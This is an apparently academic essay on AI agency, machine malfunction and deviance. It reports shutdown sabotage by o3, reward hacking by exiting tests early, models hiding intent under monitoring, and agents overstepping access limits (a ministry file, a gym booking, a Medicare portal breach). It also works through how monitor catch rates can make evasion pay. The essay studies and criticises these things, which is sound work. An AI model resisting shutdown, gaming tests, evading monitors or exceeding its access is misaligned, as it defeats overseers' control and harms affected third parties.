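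They explain why with twins called Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so we have to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then happily confess to whatever Betty did, and only punishing both will deter them, so for purposes of deterrence the twins are a single agent.

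If we can try out different groupings and compare them, we can use goals to identify the agent, even though we wanted to find the agent in order to say what its goals were. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman look for the entities whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing simple and coherent sets of beliefs and desires to them, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. We can predict the behaviour of seventeen copies with one goal if they hand over their results and drop whatever another copy has finished, but seventeen goals will probably work better if the copies compete for the same computing time.

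Which entity we treat as having a goal changes what we should say about the two planners' agents, and about what happens to the goal when a conversation ends.

| Bearer of the goal | The two planners' agents are | When a conversation closes, the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | one system that behaves inconsistently | can remain as a disposition |
| Conversation or thread | two systems with different priorities | lapses unless someone resumes the thread |
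| Character across conversations | one character, or two if the differences are too great | can reappear wherever the model plays that character |
| Group of instances | separate, unless they share a goal | remains while other members pursue it |

Whose goals they are also affects what would count as resisting shutdown. Arbel and colleagues note that if all the running copies of a model share a goal, ending one conversation doesn't threaten that goal. If the agent is instead a particular conversation and its notes, the model's weights could leak onto the internet without the agent having escaped. Two copies may not share a goal even when their goals are worded identically. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when her friend climbs it. Similarly, an agent can hand the job to a copy if its goal is that the planner gets her figure, but not if its goal is to be the one who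 helps her.

There is a little evidence on how models treat such differences. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when also told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. But the increase may have come from the shutdown being permanent, or from the wording evoking the many stories in which a machine fights for its life. A better test would keep the shutdown permanent and vary only whether another copy existed.

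### Goals that people supply

People give AI systems their goals. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that this prevents the goals from being the systems' own. Her main example is software that monitors users' mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the evidence is unclear. She says we can't explain this by the workings of the software alone, because it makes sense only given the designers' goal of getting people to seek help.

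Popa accepts that AI systems can set their own goals, but she holds that these are sub-goals that serve goals people chose. Animals differ, in her view, because nobody chose their goals of survival and reproduction. Even artificial organisms that reproduced would not be like animals, since scientists might have designed them to reproduce only because it was cheaper than building each generation. She concludes that an AI system can have minimal agency, but that its goals belong to the people who researched, designed and approved it. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, doesn't grant AI systems even minimal agency. He regards them as tools because their "intentions" come from outside, and he attributes any unpredictability to error or to randomness that developers built in.

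The argument has some force for the planner's agent. Trying another address is useful only for getting the figure, and the figure matters only because the planner has a talk to give. Without her purposes, it is hard to say why one spreadsheet would be better than another.

Even if human goals explain why a system exists, the system may have other goals. Nobody wanted the CoinRun agent to run to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin, but it did. Popa discusses a similar case, in which a robot toy learns to run around the apartment and injures a child. She says the designers should have allowed for safety as well as entertainment, which seems right as a judgement about who was at fault. But a parent who wants to know where the toy will run next has to find out what it has learned to do, and she may not be able to work that out from the designers' goals.

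Arbel and colleagues make the same point about current agents. They argue that training, instructions and surroundings all shape an agent's goals, and that these influences are vague and often conflict, so the agent's goals are not a copy of the user's or the developer's. This is a good objection to the idea that the agent's goals are simply human goals. But it doesn't show that a goal nobody intended belongs to the agent, because a miscalibrated thermostat also holds a temperature nobody intended.

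### A soldier, a dog and an agent

Defenders of machine purposes often reply that human goals come from outside too. Evolution made us want food and company, and our parents and teachers gave us many of our other goals. If people owned only the goals that started with them, nobody would own any. But Popa could point out that evolution had no purpose in making us hungry, whereas a developer has one in making an agent helpful. We therefore need cases in which someone deliberately gives another person a goal.

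A sergeant orders a soldier to hold a bridge until dark. If the soldier cares about holding the bridge, he will look for weak points the sergeant missed and be dismayed if it falls. If he doesn't, he will stand where he was told and hope nobody comes. The sergeant's purpose is the same in both cases, so whether holding the bridge is the soldier's own goal depends on how he responds to the order.

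A handler trains a dog to find explosives in luggage by throwing it a ball whenever it finds some. She wants aircraft to be safe, but the dog knows nothing about aircraft. It wants the ball, and perhaps it has come to enjoy the search. These goals are the dog's own, even though the handler deliberately used the first and produced the second. She can therefore give the dog a goal without sharing it.

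The planner's agent resembles the dog in some ways, because training gave it dispositions that may not match the trainers' purposes. But the handler could train the dog only because it already liked chasing balls. A network has no likes before training, and a high score doesn't please it. Someone who sides with Popa can say that the network's goals, unlike the dog's new ones, didn't grow out of goals it already had. This difference seems more serious than the fact that people supplied the goals. It isn't clearly decisive, though, because an animal's first wants didn't grow out of earlier ones either.

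Another reply is that a system owns its goals if it can refuse or revise them. The soldier can refuse an order to fire on civilians, and the dog can lie down when it is tired. Language models refuse some requests too, so they aren't simply extensions of their users. However, developers train them to refuse, and a refusal may show only that the developer's instructions outrank the user's. The soldier also learned the laws of war from instructors, but we don't say that his refusal belongs to them, partly because he could think about those laws and reject some of them.

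Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, make this ability a condition of full autonomy. They say that current AI systems can adjust their behaviour in response to feedback but can't critically revise their basic values. They compare these systems to people whose upbringing was oppressive, since training imposes values on them that they can't examine. In making this comparison, they may concede more than they intend. A woman brought up to believe that she must always obey her husband might not be autonomous, but she has goals and may pursue them with great ingenuity. If AI systems were like her, they would have goals but lack self-government.

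Whether an agent can revise its goals also depends on whether the agent is the conversation or the trained model. Suppose the planner persuades her agent that respecting the ministry's restrictions matters more than getting the figure, and it stops trying to get round them for the rest of the conversation. If the agent is the conversation, it has changed its priorities in response to an argument. But the trained model has not changed, and tomorrow it will treat another planner's request exactly as it would have before. A person who accepts an argument usually still accepts it in her next conversation.

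### Having something to lose

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde approached ownership differently in 2009, asking what it takes for anything to go well or badly for the system itself. As Popa reports it, they define an agent as a system that is distinguishable from its environment, does something by itself in that environment, and does so according to some goal or norm.

Popa lets people supply the norm, which is why her monitoring software counts as a minimal agent. Barandiaran and his co-authors are stricter, requiring the norm to arise from the system's own need to keep itself in existence. A bacterium makes the membrane that separates it from the surrounding water, and it swims under its own power. Sugar is good for it, whether or not anyone is watching, because without a source of energy it would fall apart. In Bedau's terms, the bacterium benefits from its own activity,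 unlike a marble in a bowl.

The planner's agent does badly on all three counts. It doesn't produce its own boundary, since engineers decide where one run ends and the next begins. It takes many steps without help, but only because a person started it and an ordinary program keeps calling the model. Its continued existence doesn't depend on finding the waiting time. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) examined how engineers build and train language models and extend them into agent-like systems. They concluded that a language model is not an agent in this demanding sense.

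The soldier is a difficult case for this account. He may hold the bridge knowing that he will probably die there, and the goal is still his even though it works against his survival. A defender can say that people maintain more than their bodies. The soldier is also maintaining his life as a comrade, which running away would end even if he survived. This answer is reasonable, but it means that norms can come from something other than metabolism. We could then ask whether a machine might also have a way of carrying on that it would need to maintain.

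The dog meets the conditions easily because it is alive, but it raises a different problem, which is that finding explosives does nothing to keep it alive. At most, the search is connected to its survival through an appetite for play that helped its ancestors. So the account explains why a dog can have goals better than it explains why this particular goal is the dog's.

Engineers and lawmakers could also create something that came closer to meeting the conditions. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that people would own and AI systems would run. It would hold money and pay for its own computing, and it would fail if its money ran out. The proposal is meant to make legal penalties effective, but it would also give the corporation something to lose, and corporations that managed their resources badly would disappear. Unlike the bacterium, however, a bankrupt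 corporation could leave its models intact, with their weights undamaged on a disk. This difference is large if having goals depends on being precarious. It is smaller if an organised activity only has to sustain itself, but then ordinary companies might also have goals that don't belong to their members.

### Degrees of agency

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that agency has several aspects, each of which comes in degrees, and that it is a mistake to look for one sharp line between agents and everything else. They argue that we can study these aspects in machines without assuming that every agent must resemble a human adult.

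Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a well-known account of this kind in 2004. They started from the idea of a level of abstraction, which is a choice of what to observe about a system and what values each observation can take. At a suitable level, they said, an agent is interactive (it and its environment affect each other), autonomous (it can operate on its own) and adaptable (it learns from its interactions).

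Whether a system counts as adaptable can depend on the level at which we observe it. An agent that avoids the file server after a warning about invented data has adapted if we observe its requests, but not if we observe only its parameters, which have not changed. Formosa and colleagues use the same three criteria and conclude that current AI systems lack the autonomy and adaptability of even a bacterium, partly because they say these systems respond mechanically and cannot learn from experience in real time. That description fits the parameters better than an agent that can use what it has just read.

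Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, criticised Floridi and Sanders for choosing a level of abstraction that leaves out the designers. She called these systems moral entities but not moral agents, because people make them and use them in social settings. Popa agrees that the three features are incomplete, since none of them concerns goals. Leaving out the designers is clearly a mistake when deciding who is to blame, though it may be harmless when predicting what an agent will do at a closed page.

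Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces the three features with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. He uses "intentionality" to mean acting for reasons, not "aboutness", its usual meaning in philosophy. Like Chai and Railton, he gives each system a profile instead of a total. The table below applies his definitions to a thermostat and the planner's agent.

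| Dimension | What raises the score | Thermostat | Planner's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking a state despite disturbances; at a high level, choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes | Minimal | Minimal, perhaps high |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; at a high level, relying on learning | Minimal | Mixed |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | High, but very narrow | Low to moderate |
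| Planning | Having learned to take steps for the sake of later ones; at a high level, making coherent long-term plans | None | Above minimal |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons | None | Disputed |

The thermostat scores surprisingly high on efficacy because it acts directly and successfully on the physical world without assistance or monitoring, which is Dung's criterion for the highest level. The dimension measures how little help a system needs rather than how much it can do. Dung gives language models without tools no efficacy because they only produce text for people to act on. The planner's agent has some efficacy because its requests reach real servers, but its score isn't high because Dung gives little credit for acting in a purely virtual environment or under human supervision.

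The agent has learned almost everything it knows, but it waits for someone to give it a task. Dung counts this waiting against ChatGPT's autonomy. A company could have a timer start the agent every morning, but that would hardly make it more purposeful. Dung's higher level of autonomy is more relevant to whether the goals are the agent's own. A system at that level can learn enough to develop new goals that its designer didn't intentionally give it, as cats do over their lifetimes. The planner's agent can form new sub-goals in an hour, but they are usually lost when the conversation ends.

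A system is highly goal-directed only if it represents how good different outcomes are, separately represents what each action would lead to, and combines the two to choose. Dung contrasts this with habit, in which the system has learned only that a certain action tends to work in a certain situation. We can't tell from the agent's record which of these made it change the year in the file's address.

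The agent's planning score is more secure. Dung counts systems trained by reinforcement learning as minimal planners because they learn to accept a smaller reward now for a larger one later. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems completed software tasks that take expert engineers nearly five hours, and newer systems can handle longer ones. These figures measure how long the work takes a person, so they don't show how far ahead the system planned at any moment.

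Intentionality is the hardest dimension to score. Dung says a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them, whether or not it is conscious. A belief in his sense has to combine with other beliefs and with different goals, and has to change when new evidence arrives. Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) suggests that the word "belief" needs less caution as engineers add capabilities. A simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water, but a robot with a camera can, and the planner's agent can at least check what is on the server. The agent can also write that a closed page is a reason to stop, and then stop. This would count as reflection only if the agent stopped because it had weighed that reason, and its own account can't establish that it did.

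## Errors and malfunctions in machines

To say that a machine has malfunctioned, we need to know what it was supposed to do. Philosophers have disagreed about whether we can work this out from its physical behaviour, even for a pocket calculator.

### Two kinds of error

Turing (1950), replying to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. In an error of conclusion, the machine's output, interpreted as a statement, is false. A machine that has no fault but repeatedly types "0 = 1" makes an error of conclusion every time. Any machine that generalises from past cases will also sometimes make errors of conclusion.

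Turing thought the claim that machines cannot make mistakes came from confusing errors of functioning with errors of conclusion. Philosophers tend to discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical objects with no parts to wear out and so, by definition, make no errors of functioning. But an abstract machine can still make an error of conclusion by printing a false statement.

A machine can also print a falsehood because it is working properly. Turing's paper describes a game in which a computer has to pass for a person in typed conversation. Perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a computer, so he expected its program to insert mistakes deliberately. A mechanical fault would probably cause it to make an unsuitable kind of mistake.

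### A calculator that returns 7

Suppose a calculator shows 7 when someone enters 2 + 3. The fault could lie in at least four places.

If a calculator shows 7 for 2 + 3, the cause may be a hardware fault. The right answer in binary is 101, and if the wire for the middle digit is stuck on, the calculator shows 111, which is 7. A programmer may also have typed *x* + *x* + *y* instead of *x* + *y*. Or the programmer may have correctly followed a bad specification, such as one that added a delivery charge of 2 to every total when the shop manager wanted plain totals. Finally, the calculator may be working correctly, and the user may have forgotten to clear a 2 left over from her last sum.

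| Where the fault lies | What the calculator works out | 4 + 2 gives | Another copy gives, for 2 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | *x* + *y*, with the middle digit stuck at 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Code | *x* + *x* + *y* | 10 | 7 |
| Specification | *x* + *y* + 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Use | *x* + *y*, on top of whatever she left in | 6, once cleared | 5 |

Only the stuck wire causes an error of functioning in Turing's sense, and even the damaged calculator gets 4 + 2 right. By testing more sums and more copies, we could learn which rule a calculator follows, but not whether a programmer had made a slip, because some customer might have wanted *x* + *x* + *y*. To find a slip, we have to read the specification, and to find a fault in the specification, we have to ask the manager.

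Philosophers of computing call all such failures "miscomputation". Gualtiero Piccinini says that a system miscomputes unless it follows every step of the procedure it is supposed to follow until it produces the correct output. Dewhurst (2020) reports in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that Piccinini lists five standards for judging whether a system has miscomputed: the designer's intentions, the blueprint, what the manufacturer actually built, correct programming and correct use. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classify errors by the level of design at which they arise, and conclude that what philosophers usually call malfunction is only one type of error. They follow Turing in separating errors of functioning from errors of design.

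### Kripke's argument

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that even what counts as a hardware fault depends on what somebody meant the machine to do. He first published the argument in a long footnote to his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The book as a whole presents "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). But Burgess (2016) explains in *Kripke on Functionalism* that Kripke defended the point about machines as his own view in a 1984 lecture attacking functionalism, the theory that mental states are like the states of a running program.

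Take a machine that seems to multiply. We might say that it multiplies because it gives the product of any two numbers, but no physical machine does, since its storage runs out. For very large numbers it gives a wrong answer or none. Burgess invents a rival function, "nultiplication", to show why this matters. For some number *N* larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, let

nult(x, y) = xy if x and y are both less than N, and 0 otherwise.

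Every answer we will ever get from the machine fits both functions. Kripke argues that we can't settle which one it computes by replying that it would also give the true product of larger numbers if it never broke down or ran out of storage, because to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do. If the machine is supposed to nultiply, 0 is the correct output for two enormous numbers, and a machine that gave their product would be faulty. We may be able to tell from physics whether a machine is malfunctioning *as a multiplier* or *as a nultiplier*, but not which of the two it is. Buechner (2012), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, also presents the argument as a refutation of functionalism at what many consider its strongest point.

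A machine's behavior alone doesn't show whether it is malfunctioning. We rarely notice this because we know who made our machines and why. But if a calculator fell from the sky and showed 7 for 2 + 3, its finder could say either that one of its wires was stuck or that it was a working device for adding two numbers and then setting the middle binary digit of the sum to 1.

Some philosophers reply that the machine computes the simplest function that roughly fits its outputs, and that multiplication is simpler than nultiplication. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that a measure based on human judgement would itself need interpreting. Burgess discusses a newer version of the reply, based on David Lewis's work, in which some functions are more natural than others regardless of what people think. He finds this hard to believe and wonders whether Kripke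 has a better answer. *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, an earlier reply, argued that the standard account of computing a function can avoid Kripke's criticisms without circular reasoning.

Even if simplicity can sometimes identify the function, it seems to give the wrong answer for an ordinary calculator with an eight-digit display. The calculator may show "E" when someone adds 1 to 99,999,999. The designer chose "E" to warn that the answer won't fit, so the calculator is working properly. But the simplest function that roughly fits its outputs is addition, and by that standard the "E" is a failure.

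Malfunctions can still be more than a matter of opinion. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* argues that an artefact must have an intended function, but that its malfunctions are still part of reality and not only of our concepts. That seems right for the calculator. What its designer intended is a fact about the past, and someone who says that the "E" is a fault is wrong about that fact.

### Whether software can break

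In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) divide malfunctions differently. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than we can justifiably expect of things of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it usually starts the car but fails when the gap lines up with the flywheel. An artefact *misfunctions* if it does its job but has an avoidable bad side effect. One model of camera took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer. Petrol cars pollute, but Floridi and colleagues don't count this as a misfunction as long as no comparable car can run without polluting.

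Floridi and colleagues treat "without burning anyone" as a constraint on how a camera does its job, rather than as part of the job. One might object that the job is to take pictures without burning anyone, so the hot camera fails at it. They reply that nobody could finish the list of harms that a camera should avoid.

"On Malfunctioning Software" argues that software cannot dysfunction. Every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so one copy can't be less reliable than the others unless the hardware is at fault. In 2008, several thousand computers failed to start after an update to the online game EVE Online used the same file name as the operating system's start-up file. Every copy of the update had the same flaw, so none was worse than a normal copy. For the same reason, the paper argues, single copies can't misfunction either. A whole type of software can misfunction, but only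 loosely and by comparison, as when one word processor restarts after a certain sequence of commands and a similar one doesn't. Even then, the paper attributes the fault to the design.

Their argument depends partly on which standard they choose. They imagine a program that somebody meant to multiply but wrote so that it adds, and they say we should judge its copies against addition. If we always judge code by the function it contains, it can't fall short. But the distinction still has a practical use. If a calculator has a stuck wire, a shop can solve the problem by swapping the calculator for another copy, but swapping one programmed to compute *x* + *x* + *y* for another copy would achieve nothing.

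Dewhurst goes further and denies that hardware faults are miscomputations. Suppose an electronic gate receives two signals, each 0 or 1 volt, and switches on if they add up to more than 1.5 volts. It switches on only if both signals are on, so it computes AND. If wear lowers the threshold to 0.5 volts, the gate switches on when either signal is on, so it computes OR. Dewhurst accepts that the gate has malfunctioned, but says that it computes correctly by the rule its new structure embodies. He mentions Tucker's alternative, that a mechanism miscomputes when its actual function differs from its proper function. They disagree mainly about the word "miscomputation", since both say that the gate's behaviour has changed and that its owner wanted AND.

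de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object to blaming every software failure on either hardware or design. They say this assumes that a program is self-contained and that its engineer controls everything the machine does. Modern software is too complex for anyone to find every fault in it reliably, and running it involves many other programs and people. They conclude that its performance can vary for the worse without either a hardware failure or a design error. In such a case there may be no single, clear answer to what failed and why.

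### Rules that nobody wrote

This scheme is much harder to apply to learned systems. Suppose the planner's agent finds a table giving an average wait of 14 weeks and reports 41. The chips may have worked, and the ordinary program that runs the network may have done every multiplication correctly. But no line of code swaps the digits, so there is no equivalent of the programmer's *x* + *x* + *y*. The rule the network followed is spread over billions of parameters adjusted during training.

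We could still call this a design error and blame the training data or the scoring, but it is unlike a coding error in the calculator, which was a difference between the rule a programmer meant to write and the one she wrote. The developers of a language model design a process that produces a rule, and nobody writes the rule itself.

Turing had already suggested making machines this way. He proposed programming something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and educating it partly by rewards and punishments. He had tried this with one simple machine, though he thought his method too unorthodox to count as a real success. He also noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. A mark of pass or fail carries at most one bit. If an agent takes 300 steps to find a figure and gets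 a pass, it can't learn from the mark that its trainers would have objected to step 212.

Comparing the agent with other copies doesn't help much either. If it misreads a table in one run out of fifty, every copy with the same parameters and settings will misread it just as often. Floridi and colleagues say that a cheap dart gun isn't dysfunctional if it hits the target as often as other guns of its type, and by that reasoning the agent isn't dysfunctional. But planners don't care whether other copies are equally unreliable, so they need a different standard.

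Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that this standard comes entirely from the people who receive the output. He claims that no fact about an isolated system determines whether its output is correct or justified, and that so-called hallucinations, in which a model fluently states falsehoods, are not failures of reasoning. He relies on the same considerations about rules as Kripke, which are a good reason to look beyond the network for the standard. But they don't show that only receivers can set it. A developer can publish a standard before anyone has used the model, and an invented figure doesn't become correct because a receiver is pleased with it.

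Burgess remarks that one can't ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying, but a language model will almost certainly answer "multiplying" if asked. This doesn't settle the question, because something still has to make the model's word "multiplying" mean multiplication. Kripke raises the same problem about people. The answer is also weak evidence about the process inside the network. Claude, for example, gave a mistaken account of how it had added 36 and 59.

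### Four standards for one agent

At least four standards could define what a language-model agent was supposed to do. The training objective is whatever the developer's scoring rewarded. Developers may also publish a specification of how the model should behave. An operator, such as the hospital, adds its own instructions. The user also has a purpose, which is often evident even if she doesn't state it.

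These can conflict. Suppose the training score depended only on whether a figure was correct, while the published specification requires the model to respect access restrictions and be honest. Suppose also that the hospital has told the agent to always return a figure, and the planner wants one she can defend at a public meeting. When the agent encounters the ministry's notice, it could report that the page is closed, fetch the file by another route, or make up an estimate and present it as official.

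| Standard | Report the closure | Fetch the file | Make up an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training score | Fails | Meets | Fails, unless lucky |
| Published specification | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| Hospital's instruction | Fails | Meets | Meets the letter |
| Planner's purpose | Unmet, but she can phone the ministry | Doubtful, if someone asks where she got it | Fails |

None of the three responses meets every standard. Kripke's appeal to the designer doesn't settle the matter, because the developer and the hospital both shaped the agent but wanted different things.

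Developers can rank the standards. OpenAI's published Model Spec puts the company's own rules above an operator's instructions, and an operator's instructions above a user's. Such a ranking shows what the developer wants when instructions conflict, but training may have rewarded something else. If the score favoured fetching the file, an agent that fetches it is doing what training shaped it to do but failing the developer's specification. Theories such as Millikan's, which base a thing's function on its history of selection, would tend to imply that the agent is functioning properly. An engineer checking the product before release would judge it by the specification, which is the right standard for her purpose.

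If the agent's job is to find figures, and respecting restrictions is a constraint on how it does so, then fetching the file looks more like the overheating camera than the worn starter motor. But Floridi and colleagues count a bad effect as a misfunction only if the artefact could have avoided it while still doing its job. If the figure was available nowhere else, the agent couldn't have found it without getting round the notice. In that case, fetching the file is a misfunction only if we describe the job more generally, as finding figures that are open to the planner. A comparable agent that found those figures and stopped at notices would then show that the effect was avoidable.

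### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Specification gaming is satisfying an objective as written without achieving what its author wanted. It is common in programming, where developers often score a model's work with automatic tests.

A program can meet one standard of correctness and fail another. Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and supplies three tests: 2000 (yes), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). The agent writes a function that returns "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for everything else. It passes all three tests, but it gets 23 of the 24 leap years between 2001 and 2100 wrong, so it is right for only 77 of those 100 years. Like multiplication and nultiplication, the true rule and the list of stored answers agree on every case that anyone has checked, but here entering 2028 is enough to reveal a disagreement.

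Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a real case in a 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They were training a model on programming tasks scored by tests. The model learned to make the program exit before all the tests had run, which the scoring system counted as a success, so it could get full marks without writing working code. Under the policy-gradient formula, training pushes a model towards such a trick whenever the trick passes more often than genuine attempts do, so the push is strongest on the hardest tasks.

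The early exit was correct according to the training score, but it failed the researchers' purpose, which was to get working code. If an operator had written only "make the tests pass", some people would say the model had obeyed, and others would say that a test which never runs hasn't passed. The faulty specification is the closest match in the calculator example, because the scoring system worked as written but its programmers had written the wrong thing. Floridi and colleagues would presumably agree and hold the designers responsible.

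That account works well for the training run but less well once a company sells the model. A customer who asks for working code and gets code that exits early has not written a bad specification, and she has no access to the scoring that produced the habit. If a comparable model would have solved the problem or admitted that it couldn't, hers has an avoidable fault, even though its parameters haven't changed since training. This fault doesn't show that the model gamed the tests deliberately, because a network could learn the trick as a habit without representing what the tests were for.

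The same act can also be what someone wants. An engineer who suspected her test program was easy to bypass might ask an agent to make it report a pass without writing working code. If the agent made the program exit early, it would have done its job, much as Turing's computer does when it prints a wrong sum.

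## Deviance from social and legal norms

Many of the rules an agent can break were set by, or protect, people who never asked it for anything. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the gym allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) notes that the assistant completed the user's task in a way that the user had not explicitly approved and that the assistant could not undo. The gym and the other customer had grounds for complaint even though the assistant had completed the task.

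Sociologists have studied such departures from other people's rules for more than a century. Their theories are about people, so before applying them to machines we need to know whether they require the offender to intend the offence.

### Three theories of human deviance

Émile Durkheim argued in 1895 that crime is a normal feature of every society. He imagined a community of saints without crimes as we know them, where small faults that most people overlook would cause as much scandal as crimes do elsewhere. On his view, an act is a crime because it offends feelings that the community strongly shares. He also thought that some offenders anticipate a later morality, and gave the example of Socrates, whom Athens condemned for his independence of thought.

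This theory requires a community that reacts, but it includes little about the offender's intentions. A machine could offend a community's feelings without intending anything. Durkheim's reason for calling crime normal is harder to apply to machines. He thought that people in any society differ from one another, so some will always depart from the norm. Copies of one model are much more alike than people are. They do get different tasks and make some random choices, so if enough copies are running, a few will probably break any given rule simply because there are so many chances to.

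In 1938, Robert Merton explained deviance as the result of a mismatch between the goals a society promotes and the means it accepts for reaching them. American society encouraged everyone to get rich but gave many people no respectable way to do so. Merton used the term "innovator" for someone who accepts the goal but pursues it by unaccepted means, and he named four other responses. Among students facing an exam, a conformist studies for a good mark, an innovator cheats to get one, a ritualist attends every lecture but no longer cares about the mark, a retreatist drops out, and a rebel campaigns to replace exams with something else.

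Merton wanted to explain why some groups break rules more often than others, so he didn't have to show that any particular offender had planned an offence. But his categories depend on what people accept. A conformist and a ritualist may behave the same way, and we can distinguish them only by what they care about. His theory therefore requires people who have goals and attitudes to rules, even if they have no criminal intent.

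Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that an act is deviant because other people apply a rule to it and treat whoever did it as an offender. The offender's intentions matter only if those people care about them, and a person can be labeled deviant for something she never did. This is the easiest of the three theories to apply to machines.

If deviance consists in other people's reaction, though, an OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 became deviant only when somebody noticed it, which is an awkward result. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI became aware of the breach in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later told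 journalists that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". Becker wrote about "secret deviants", whose rule-breaking nobody sees, but they are hard to fit into his definition. It seems better to say that the agent broke a rule in June and that people found out later.

### Agents that can break a rule knowingly

Programmers can build a norm into a machine as a fixed constraint, so that the machine never considers breaking it. In *Deliberative Normative Agents* (1999), Cristiano Castelfranchi, Frank Dignum, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur instead designed an agent that represents norms explicitly and can decide whether to follow them. The agent may learn from others that a norm is in force, and can then adopt it. An adopted norm works as a meta-goal, a goal about the agent's own deliberation. It affects which goals the agent forms and pursues, and which plans it considers and chooses.

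If engineers had built the hospital planner's agent this way, it could have been in any of three states when it fetched the ministry's file, and the ministry's server would have logged the same request in each case. The agent might have had no record that the ministry kept non-staff out. It might have had the record but never adopted the norm. Or it might have adopted the norm and then decided that the planner's need outweighed it. The second and third would be knowing violations, but only the third would involve a conflict between the agent's own commitments.

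Castelfranchi and his colleagues thought that being able to break norms could be useful, as well as being able to follow them. A self-driving car that must never cross a solid white line will hit a cyclist who falls in front of it, even if the other lane is empty. A car that represents both the rule and its purpose could cross the line. Labelling part of a program "norms", like labelling a store "intentions", doesn't show that the program can do this, and a language-model agent usually has no such part.

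Designers of computer systems can make a violation impossible, or they can allow it to happen and then detect and punish it. To prevent violations, the ministry could put its files behind a login that only staff can pass. Prevention works on any program, whatever is going on inside it. But the designer has to anticipate every way of breaking the rule, and a machine has to be able to check the rule. A login can check for a staff password but not whether someone is using a file fairly. It also keeps out a doctor who has a good reason to see a file but has forgotten her password.

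Detection and punishment leave room for exceptions, but they require more of the agent. Suppose it values getting the file now at 10 and asking the ministry tomorrow at 6, and expects a penalty *P* if anyone catches it. If the probability of being caught is *d*, it does better to wait only if

10 − dP < 6.

If the ministry catches one violation in five, the penalty has to be more than 20. The penalty deters only an agent that expects it and takes it into account.

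Developers can also apply penalties in training, where they can work without the model expecting them. Suppose an attempt to get round a block scores 1 if the monitor misses it and −1 if the monitor catches it, and the monitor again catches one in five. The average score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an honest report that the page is closed scores 0, training will still favour getting round the block, but if the report scores 0.7, training will favour the report. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that OpenAI now rewards models for stopping safely. Punishing whatever the monitor sees can backfire. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising "bad thoughts" in reasoning traces produced models that hid their intent and kept misbehaving.

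### Deviant, unlawful and criminal behaviour

Two recent works in criminology define deviance for AI agents. Campedelli's *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. Deviant behaviour diverges from established technical, social or normative expectations, even if it breaks no formal rule. His example is two AI agents that collude to distort prices in an online marketplace without doing anything explicitly illegal. Unlawful behaviour breaks a codified rule, such as a privacy regulation or a contract. Criminal behaviour is the subset of unlawful behaviour that falls under criminal law, such as fraud or breaking into a computer system.

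The distinction keeps people from calling every departure from a norm a crime. Campedelli adds that deviant patterns may give an early warning of worse ones. We could call the gym assistant's behaviour deviant straight away and leave a lawyer to decide whether the booking limit was a contract term.

However, the first category is very broad, because Campedelli measures deviance against "norms of proper functioning", which include what users expect. An agent that misreads a table and reports 41 weeks instead of 14 does not do what its user expects, so it would count as deviant as well as malfunctioning. His definition also gives no way to decide cases where people expect different things.

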